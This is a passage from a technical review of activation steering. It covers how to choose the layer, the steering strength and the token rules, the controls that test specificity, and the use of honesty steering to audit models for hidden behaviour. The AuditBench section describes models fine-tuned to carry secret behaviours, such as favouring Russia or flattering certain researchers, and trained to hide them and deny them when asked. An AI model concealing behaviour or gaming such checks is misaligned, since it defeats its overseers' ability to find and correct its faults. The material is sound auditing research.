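*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt instead of using a single fixed layer. This may steer better on average, but it has a drawback for debugging, because two answers steered at different layers have not been tested in quite the same way.

### How hard to push

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse what happens between a push too weak to matter and one that produces gibberish, using a simplified model whose token scores are linear in the hidden state. Their assumptions imply that steering with coefficient α changes the probability of each next token z as follows:

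p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · e^(αM(z))

Here p₀(z) is the unsteered probability, and M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive example texts minus its average after the negative ones.

Suppose three tokens have unsteered probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. At α = 2 the probabilities become 0.29, 0.51 and 0.20. At α = 4 they are 0.02, 0.25 and 0.73. The second token's probability rises and then falls. At higher α the third token has nearly all the probability, so a model in that state would repeat it over and over.

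Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens belonging to the target concept peak at larger coefficients than the rest. The text is therefore both on target and varied over some range of coefficients. This range shifts with the prompt, so one fixed coefficient will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. The theory assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, which they admit is unrealistic, but they tested its predictions on eleven language models and report that the predictions hold.

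The usable range of steering strengths can end abruptly. In a small experiment, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered Qwen-3B toward simply acknowledging what a user had said, on 60 messages that called for this. The share of suitable replies rose from 65% without steering to 82% at a coefficient of 0.5 and 98% at 1.0, but at 1.5 the replies were no longer coherent.

Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because they are scaled differently. In that experiment, a coefficient of 1 meant a push as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. For Herbster and colleagues' fixed push, it means a length equal to the distance between the average honest and dishonest responses along the direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the length of the push divided by the typical length of the hidden state. By this measure, a push of length 5 is 0.1 in a layer where hidden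 states typically have length 50, and 0.5 where they have length 10.

### Choosing an operating point

Herbster and colleagues call a combination of layer, coefficient and token positions an operating point. They choose the one with the highest honesty score among those that keep at least 90% of the coherence of the honestly prompted model. That model scored 95 for coherence, so the cutoff is 85.5. For the fixed push on Llama, they chose layer 26 and a coefficient of 4, which scored 75 for honesty and 89 for coherence.

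This rule has some weaknesses. Coherence here means fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, so a coherent answer can still be wrong. Herbster and colleagues don't describe a separate set of scenarios for choosing the settings, so the reported scores may slightly overstate how well steering works. For honesty on Qwen, all three chosen coefficients were the largest tried, so the best setting may lie outside the range tested.

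Raj limits the loss of accuracy instead. Raj first chooses a layer based only on the target behaviour, comparing coefficients of +1 and −1 at every layer, then trying nine coefficients between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around the best one. At the chosen layer, Raj picks the coefficient with the largest effect that keeps the accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The pessimistic end of the confidence interval has to stay within that limit. Raj then tests the same setting on new questions.

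Raj tried this with mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effects on behaviour were similar on new questions, with a correlation of 0.945 between effects on the original and new questions. The limits on accuracy loss were harder to meet. Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings chosen under the 1-point limit still had a reliable effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

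Some of the failures under the 1-point budget are probably noise. Each benchmark had between 1,172 and 1,500 new questions. If steering changes 3% of 1,500 answers, with as many corrected as made wrong, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the budget itself. A 3-point budget seems more practical for test sets of this size.

### Steering the prompt as well as the answer

An operator can steer every token, including the prompt, or only the tokens the model writes. Herbster and colleagues tried both and found that steering every token raised honesty scores much more, with little change in coherence. On Llama, the fixed push gave an honesty score of 75 when they steered every token and 38 when they steered only the response, compared with 24 without steering. On Qwen, the scores were 80 and 45.

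Their explanation is that steering the prompt's hidden states weakens the instruction to deflect before the model begins its answer. If so, part of the gain may come from weakening an instruction to lie rather than from making the model honest despite it. This matters for debugging because a fault trained into the weights comes with no such instruction to weaken. However, the same direction also raised honesty on a separate test of lying and helped expose hidden behaviour from fine-tuning, so weakening the instruction is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

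### Three rules for moving tokens

Adding the same vector to every token's activation also changes activations that need no correction. Herbster and colleagues therefore compare this rule with two others, in which one first checks where the activation lies.

Let v̂ be the honesty direction with length 1, and let ρ = h·v̂ be a token's projection, the amount of the direction already present in its hidden state. A classifier supplies a boundary m between honest and dishonest projections. The honest responses have an average projection of μ⁺ with a standard deviation of σ⁺, and the dishonest ones have an average of μ⁻. The rules are:

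- **Fixed push:** h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂, for every token
- **Target:** h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺
- **Reflection:** h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

The target and reflection rules leave a token alone if its projection is at or above m.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest responses average +2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and dishonest ones average −2. The table shows where three tokens end up, first with small coefficients and then with the coefficients that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty on Llama.

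| Starting projection | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 0 | Reflection, α = 1 | Fixed, α = 4 | Target, α = 36 | Reflection, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 15.9 | 20 | 0.7 |
| +2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 |

With gentle coefficients, the target rule moves dishonest tokens to the honest average, and reflection is a plain mirror image. The coefficients used in practice go much further. Reflection at α = 4 sends a token seven times as far above the boundary as it started below it, and the target lies 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. (That is less extreme than it sounds, because σ⁺ comes from averages over whole responses, which should vary less than single tokens do.)

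The token at −0.1 is barely on the dishonest side, yet the fixed push moves it by 16 and the target rule moves it by 20.1, while reflection moves it by 0.8.

### The cost to ordinary answers

Herbster and colleagues measured how much steering damaged Llama using benchmarks including AlpacaEval and MMLU. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to everyday requests, so a win rate of 0.50 means the two did equally well. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

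| Rule | Honesty when told to deflect | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 0.50 | 82.2 |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 0.09 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | about 0.09 | 65.8 |
| Reflection | 62 | about 0.42 | 78.9 |

The fixed push and the target rule both passed the coherence test, with scores of 89 and 87, which shows that the test is a poor measure of answer quality.

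The target rule does so badly at leaving harmless tokens alone because of where the classifier's boundary lies. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest reports of a mistake. Its boundary separates those two groups, but nothing ensured that other text, such as recipes or exam questions, would fall on the honest side. On Llama, neutral tokens have projections near the boundary or below it. The target rule treats those below it as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target, while reflection moves them only in proportion to their distance from the boundary.

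The Qwen results support this explanation, since the target rule lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points there under honesty steering. An operator could check for the problem beforehand by running ordinary text through the model and seeing which side of the boundary it falls on. Reflection can have the same problem, because at α = 4 it moves a neutral token that lies below the boundary by eight times the token's distance from it.

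Reflection does less damage than the fixed push but also produces less honesty, especially on Qwen, where it scored 54 against 80 for the fixed push and 31 without steering. A weaker fixed push might also do less damage, so a fair comparison would measure the damage at equal honesty. In a further experiment, on toxicity in Llama, the fixed push had an AlpacaEval win rate of 0.37 even at the lowest coefficient tested, while reflection stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 at every coefficient. This partly answers the concern, because it shows that reflection's advantage there does not come only from pushing less.

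Others have reached similar conclusions about uniform steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) separates when to steer from how to steer, and intervenes strongly only when it detects unwanted behaviour. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength for each input to keep the text plausible.

A boundary should also reduce the problem that Im and Li found, where steering made some already good answers worse. But if a model is concealing something while its hidden states lie on the honest side, neither the target rule nor reflection will move them. The answer will stay the same because no steering took place, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence of honesty. Recording how many tokens the rule moved would help the auditor avoid this mistake.

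### How much supervision the direction uses

Herbster and colleagues built the honesty direction from 50 training scenarios they wrote, each with an honest and a dishonest system prompt that differ only in the closing instruction. The model wrote a response under each prompt. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each response and trained a logistic regression classifier to tell whether each average came from an honest or a dishonest prompt. The classifier's weights give the direction, and its bias term gives the boundary.

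Each response's label is the system prompt that produced it. Nobody had to judge whether a response was honest, so the direction is self-supervised in the sense used here, though it needs more than Clark's two words. Some labels could be wrong if the model did not follow its prompt, but the scores of 93 and 24 on the test scenarios suggest that Llama mostly did.

Choosing the layer and the coefficient took more supervision, because the choice depended on scores from a judge that needed a statement of the facts for each scenario. The procedure as a whole is therefore not unsupervised.

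Using a classifier instead of a mean difference probably matters little on Llama, where the two directions had an average cosine of 0.94. On Qwen the average cosine was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. Marks and Tegmark found that classifier directions could steer much less well than mean differences, so testing both on Qwen would be useful.

### Spreading the push across layers

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steer at many layers at once. They extract a separate direction at each layer by running PCA on the differences between honest and dishonest prompts. The push at layer ℓ then has the strength

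α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

This Gaussian curve peaks at layer μ and has width σ. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

The schedule was tested on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts the beliefs it expressed in a neutral setting. Higher scores mean more honesty.

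| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

The schedule beat no steering on all seven models and single-layer steering on six. It helped most clearly on the Qwen models, where steering at one layer did nothing or made the model less honest. The exception was Mistral, where single-layer steering scored almost 8 points higher than the schedule.

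Góral and colleagues describe this as spreading the same budget over more layers, but the total strength may not match that of the single-layer comparison. In the example above, the strengths add up to about 10, while the sweep they show for the 8-billion-parameter Llama used single-layer strengths of at most 2. Under the published formula, the Gaussian total stays below 2 only if σ is less than about 0.8 layers. Some of the gain could therefore come from using more total strength.

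The comparison of different ways to spread steering across layers held the total steering strength fixed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the Gaussian schedule scored 38.0, a random allocation 27.6 and a uniform one 24.3. An equal push over a block of layers around the best single layer scored 11.9, worse than no steering. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between Gaussian and uniform was under 3 points. The distribution over layers clearly matters on Llama, but the result does not show that the smooth shape helps, because the block and the Gaussian curve could have different centres as well as different shapes.

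They also tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on all of it, so the scores include questions used for tuning. The single-layer baseline had the same advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores. They did not report AlpacaEval or MMLU scores for the steered models, so it is unknown how much the schedule worsens ordinary answers.

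## Checking that a direction changes only what its name says

Even at a well-chosen operating point, a changed answer may have little to do with the trait in the direction's name. Steering might make the model favour the letter A over the letter B, or disturb it so much that almost any vector of the same length would have changed the answer. The tests below check for these problems, and each has been failed by some published directions.

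### New questions and swapped labels

Most early work on steering reported average effects, but *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured effects on individual questions. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on two chat models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, and steered each test question with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the same logit gap as Braun and colleagues at every coefficient and fitted a line to the results. A gap that rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range gives a slope of 1. A negative slope means that the vector shifts the model's answer to that question in the wrong direction.

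Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether (A) or (B) showed the behaviour so that the letters would cancel in the mean difference, but the slopes still depended on the letter. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when (B) showed the behaviour, and a self-awareness dataset was easier to steer when (A) did. The vectors also tended to work better toward "Yes" than toward "No" in datasets that used those answers.

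Suppose the behaviour contributes 1 to a vector's slope and the letter A contributes 2. The slope is 3 on questions where A shows the behaviour and −1 where B does. The average is 1, which correctly measures the behaviour's share, but the vector still shifts answers the wrong way on half the questions. Balancing the dataset doesn't fix this, but reporting results separately for each label reveals it.

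*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests mean-difference vectors while varying how the answers are written. Measured against random vectors of equal length, their average effect was 4.94 standardised units with the original answer labels, 5.49 with direct answers, 4.71 with opaque labels and zero with reversed labels. A vector that carried only the meaning of the behaviour should have kept its effect when the labels were reversed. One explanation is that these vectors carry both the meaning and a label cue, which cancel when they point to different answers.

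Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors under a plain prompt and applied them when the system prompt or the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked under the plain prompt mostly worked under the new ones, though less strongly, especially on Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for auditing, where the aim is often to bring out behaviour the model doesn't normally show. These models are old, and the exact figures may not hold for newer ones, but checking for label effects takes very little work.

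### Which behaviours respond at all

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they used a mean difference at layer 15 from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behaviour. The table compares steering against giving the same model a simple instruction.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
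|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. If so, honesty is a reasonable target for steering. But the steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance to the question, against about 80 for prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, including those with coefficients as high as 20, so smaller coefficients would probably give better scores.

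The category averages hide large differences between behaviours. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination but only 2 points higher on average across the misalignment behaviours, so it must have scored lower on some of the others. A model that has lost track of the question is also likely to make things up, so some of the extra hallucination may come from steering damaging the model.

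Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well steering worked and the distance between the positive and negative examples (the correlation was −0.045). Braun and colleagues had found that this distance does predict success when divided by the spread within each group, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Other vectors of the same length

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so an investigator can check how much of an effect comes from the direction by rescaling other vectors to the same length and adding them at the same place. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this with a Llama model that had to translate English words into Spanish and a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense.

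They gave each model ten worked examples but shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might appear with "gato". They tried to restore the task with a function vector, built by averaging the outputs of helpful attention heads over prompts with the correct answers. They added it once, at the last token. On their scale, 0 is no improvement, and 1 is the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's hidden states at the layer where they added the vector and at every later layer.

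In Llama, the function vector scored 0.824, and four other vectors of equal length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the function vector scored 0.544, but three structured alternatives scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so researchers who used only a random control would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task.

The most damaging of the three alternatives is the function vector for a different task, which shouldn't have worked at all. It isn't very surprising that the other two help, because they came from the same task. One was the difference between the correct and shuffled hidden states for the prompt in question, and the other was the average of that difference over other prompts. The Llama result is odd in another way, because the averaged difference is essentially a mean-difference vector, yet it had almost no useful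 effect at a length where the function vector worked well.

The function vectors were also 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the length of that difference, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the real hidden state from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. So the vector changed the answer without recreating the state the model is normally in at that layer when it does the task. Shih and colleagues chose these settings because steering worked well there, and neither task involves honesty. The result therefore shows that specificity can fail, but not how often it does.

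In another experiment from the same paper, an edit did change what the model was computing with. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves, then edited the model's internal representation of that value without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply made one answer more likely.

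An investigator can run a rough version of this test on honesty steering by asking the steered model both "Is this code safe?" and "Does this code have a security hole?" A model that now reports a hole it had noticed should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. If steering has only made "yes" more likely, the model will contradict itself by answering "yes" to both.

### How many controls, and which ones

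One random vector is too few as a control, because random vectors have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model with a single random direction lowered the study's "social" measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The direction under test had much larger effects, about 24 points one way and 18 the other relative to the random direction at the lower strength. If its effects had been smaller, the result could have depended on which random vector was chosen.

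*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors with 20 random vectors in tests on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several conditions, the chosen steering vector improved the score no more than some of the random ones did. This was clearest for the CheXOne model, where the gains from vectors built from pneumonia text and from images were both within or near the random range. Without the random vectors for comparison, some of those gains would have looked like better detection of the disease.

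A random vector is still a weak baseline because it isn't derived from prompts. An honesty vector comes from instructions about how to behave, and any such instruction may change the answers somewhat. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) therefore compares a vector with one built the same way for a competing target. Suppose an honesty vector raises an honesty score by 0.8, a random vector by 0.1, and a loyalty vector by 0.7. The honesty vector raises the score by 0.7 more than the random vector but only 0.1 more than the loyalty vector, so at most 0.1 of its effect can be specific to honesty.

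The subtraction works if both instructions have the same general effect on the honesty score. If one vector is stronger, the comparison favours it, so the paper runs the test both ways and averages the results. Its vectors for rival ethical frameworks were interchangeable. Loyalty or kindness would be a good rival for honesty, because both often conflict with it.

Raj reports more encouraging results for mean-difference vectors. Across 109 operating points, the vectors moved the target behaviour on new questions by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three kinds of control had effects near zero. One matched the vector's length, and another used the same examples with shuffled labels. The third matched how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, which is a stricter test than matching length because two vectors of equal length can disturb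 a model by very different amounts. The vectors' effect therefore depended on their direction. But none of the controls was a vector for a rival trait, so the result doesn't show that each vector affects only its target behaviour.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A direction may be specific and still less useful than an ordinary instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two small Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

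score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A response that is only about the concept and doesn't address the question therefore scores zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to hidden states) | 0.741 |
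| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained single direction) | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.105 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |

Prompting scored much higher than the steering methods, even though each steering method used its best strength for each concept. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one.

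The mean difference did far better at detecting concepts, with the highest average score of any method. Sparse autoencoder features did badly at both detection and steering. Picking the feature that best separated the labelled examples, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, brought detection close to the best methods but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

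Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to bad labels, even though the concept list came from the autoencoders' own feature descriptions, which might be expected to favour them. They point out that automatic labelling produces these descriptions and tends to pick out particular words and miss more abstract ideas. This explanation seems fair, since OpenAI succeeded with the toxic persona feature by ranking features by their behaviour before anyone read what activated them.

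*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on the same two models with 23 methods and a much wider set of side effects. It averaged eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and methods that need no training, such as mean differences and PCA, generally had the worst trade-off.

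The result depends partly on giving all eleven measures equal weight, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures. Yang and colleagues also note that, unlike a prompt, steering has a coefficient that researchers can raise until the effect is stronger than prompting achieves. In one set of tests on the smaller model, a trained method called A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 on the two-point scale, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

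The reply is correct, but it applies more to trained methods than to those an investigator can use without labels. At the strength with the best overall score, the mean difference raised concept expression by only 0.31, much less than prompting did. LoRA fine-tuning also exceeded prompting, at 1.08. An adjustable coefficient is still useful in debugging, because an investigator can see whether an answer changes gradually or only once the text starts to break down.

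Side effects also grew when Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering with the mean difference raised concept expression by 0.31 in both cases, but relevance fell by 0.61 instead of 0.27, and fluency by 0.58 instead of 0.26. With prompting, the loss of relevance grew only from 0.11 to 0.20. Measuring side effects only on prompts like those used to build the vector can therefore make steering look much safer than it is.

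Most of these concepts are topics or styles that the model has no incentive to hide. An instruction to be honest may be less effective when a model has learned to conceal something, and neither benchmark tests that. The results are a good reason to try the prompt first and report what it achieved, but they don't justify assuming that it would have found the same faults.

### Side effects on other traits

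Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered toward more harmful answers, less hallucination or less social bias, then checked the other targets and ten further behaviours. They measure effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

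A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, and so does a rise from 0.9 to 0.95, because each covers half the remaining distance to 1. Shifts in behaviours that the steering didn't target are called entanglement.

The most effective method, which removes a mean-difference direction throughout the network, also had the most entanglement. The usual tests for side effects, TruthfulQA and reasoning questions, mostly showed small changes. Larger changes appeared in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and anthropomorphism (the model describing itself as if it were human), and in the other target behaviours when one was steered. A researcher who checked only knowledge and reasoning would have missed these larger changes. An expanded version of the benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, covers 18 datasets and adds a third model.

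Conditional steering, which steers only when the hidden state is similar enough to a stored vector, often reduced entanglement with a small loss of effectiveness. Like the boundary rules that Herbster and colleagues tested, it leaves a fault unsteered if the fault doesn't trigger the condition.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for five separate traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B and found that their vectors had much the same effect. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The table gives effect sizes for a coefficient of 2. An effect size of 1 means the average moved by one standard deviation.

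| Vector | Did not ask the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of risky calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The first column is Yap's measure of autonomy, and the measure of deference is its exact opposite. Every vector made the model less likely to ask the user, and no vector had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns and the deference vector made the model defer less, so both moved their own trait the wrong way. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one "agency" axis, from checking with the user to acting alone.

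The conclusion is stronger for some vectors than for others. A model that calls no tools also asks the user nothing, so it scores as autonomous. Yap reports that the persistence and risk vectors mostly suppressed activity, and that at the risk vector's best setting the model called no tools in 70% of scenarios. Both vectors' scores of 1.29 may therefore reflect inactivity more than independence. The other three vectors substantially increased tool calls, which is better evidence of a shared effect, though the calls themselves differed. At the autonomy vector's best setting, 48% of the model's calls ran code, while at the tool-use vector's best setting, 88% were web searches.

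Comparing the angles between the vectors would not have revealed the overlap. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, although most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes the comparison less meaningful. As with the 800 vectors for writing code, directions that are almost perpendicular can have similar effects on behaviour. Probe accuracy was not a reliable guide to the vectors' effects either. The probes for risk and tool use were almost equally accurate at the same layer, but the tool-use vector made the model more active, while the risk vector at best left its activity unchanged.

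Yap's experiment used one model and simple counts of tool calls, so the agency axis may not exist in other models. Its method of testing every vector on every trait is still worth copying. Clark's control questions serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale, and AntiPaSTO flipped the answers to nearly half of them, according to the paper's figures.

### A checklist

| Check | Sign of failure | What to do |
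|---|---|---|
| New questions, with labels swapped and wording reversed | Many answers move the wrong way, or the effect follows the label | Report results for each label, and count wrong-way changes |
| Random and rival vectors of equal length | A rival vector has a similar effect | Use about 20 random vectors and at least one rival, and claim only the difference |
| Prompting and fine-tuning | A prompt has the same effect with less damage | Use the prompt, or explain what steering adds |
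| Other traits | An unrelated trait moves as much as the target | Rename the vector after what it changes, lower the coefficient, or steer conditionally |

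## Using honesty steering to look for hidden behaviour

An investigator with a reasonably specific honesty direction can ask a model the same questions with and without steering, then follow up on the answers that change. Researchers have tried this on models with known secrets. In one benchmark, honesty steering made an investigator worse at finding the secrets, but in a later test on some of the same kinds of model, a different honesty vector roughly doubled the success rate.

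### The case for an internal check

Clark wanted a tool for debugging alignment methods, especially those in which one AI system supervises another. In one proposal, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. In another, a weaker model's judgements are used to train a stronger one. A supervising model might learn to look helpful instead of being helpful, without the people at the end of the chain noticing. Clark suggests steering the supervisor toward honesty at each stage and asking it pointed questions.

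Clark expects such a check to be hard to game, because it works on hidden states and doesn't rely on output labels, which a model could learn to satisfy. Clark also expects it to transfer to situations unlike the training prompts. It may fail in different cases from supervised methods, so agreement between the two would be more reassuring than either alone.

The first of these premises is only partly true. The steering happens inside the model, but a person or another model still has to read and judge the answer. Training can also change hidden states, so if a developer kept retraining a model until its steered answers showed no problems, the check would lose its value just as an output test would.

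An investigator doesn't always learn more from a model's internals than from its text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would alter unexpected behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Steering might do better than reading activations because it tests cause and effect.

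These methods still need some labels. AntiPaSTO needs a small validation set to determine its sign, and Herbster and colleagues needed a judge that knew the facts to choose their settings. These labels are less dangerous than the ones Clark worries about, because nobody uses them to train the model under audit. But people can only label what they can evaluate, and naming two words instead of labelling outputs only postpones this problem, because settings that work on questions with known answers may not work on questions that no human can check.

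Transfer has better support, including the tests of Herbster and colleagues' vector described below. The idea that the two kinds of check fail differently has been tested least. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both, but if both checks miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Clark doesn't measure how much the misses overlap.

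Supervised checks sometimes fail. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of case, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors. These failures are a reason to want another kind of check, but they aren't evidence that steering would work where the detectors failed, since a steering direction also comes from a fairly narrow set of prompts.

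### Running the audit

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the questions, and what would count as a changed answer, before steering anything. Include some questions about faults the model almost certainly doesn't have.
2. Record several unsteered answers to each question. If a model mentions a security hole in 2 of 20 unsteered samples, one mention in 20 under steering means nothing, but 15 in 20 would be worth pursuing.
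3. Steer toward honesty and away from it. An answer that changes in the same way both times is more likely to reflect disturbance than honesty.
4. Repeat the questions with random and rival vectors, and on a clean model. The best clean model is usually the same one from before the training under suspicion.
5. Have someone judge the answers without knowing which ones came from steering.
6. Follow up each changed answer with steering switched off.

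Investigators can treat a steered answer as only a source of hypotheses, then choose a test to suit each one. If the answer describes a security hole, an engineer can try to exploit the hole. If it describes a habit of the model, such as favouring one country's interests, the investigator can ask the model ordinary policy questions and see whether the habit appears.

An audit usually takes more than one question, so steering needs to keep working through a conversation. Herbster and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which the model plays an agent responsible for a failure with several parts, including some based on real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A simulated user asked about one part per turn for five turns, and pressed harder whenever the model minimised or left something out. Steering kept the answers honest throughout, close to the level of the model when prompted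 to be honest, though steering by a fixed amount made the text more repetitive. Steering added no measurable time per token. But as in their single-turn tests, the instruction to conceal came from the system prompt.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests the harder case of a secret trained into the model's weights. Its main set is 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all playing a fictional model called PRISM-4 and each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

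The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected confessions with adversarial prompts, rewrote them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models, they used KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and made the models even less likely to confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training.

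The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another model grades any of them as correct. The researchers ran it 16 times per target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

One of the tools is honesty steering. For every question, the agent sees a normal reply and a steered reply of up to 100 tokens. The steering vector comes from a single contrast pair, two transcripts that differ only in the assistant's last message. The researchers recomputed the vector for each target at layer 40 and added it at every token. They chose the steering strength by checking how much the steered replies revealed about the known behaviours of 12 of the targets.

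| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3 |
| Chat and many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6 |
| Chat and many user messages written by the model | 53.2 |
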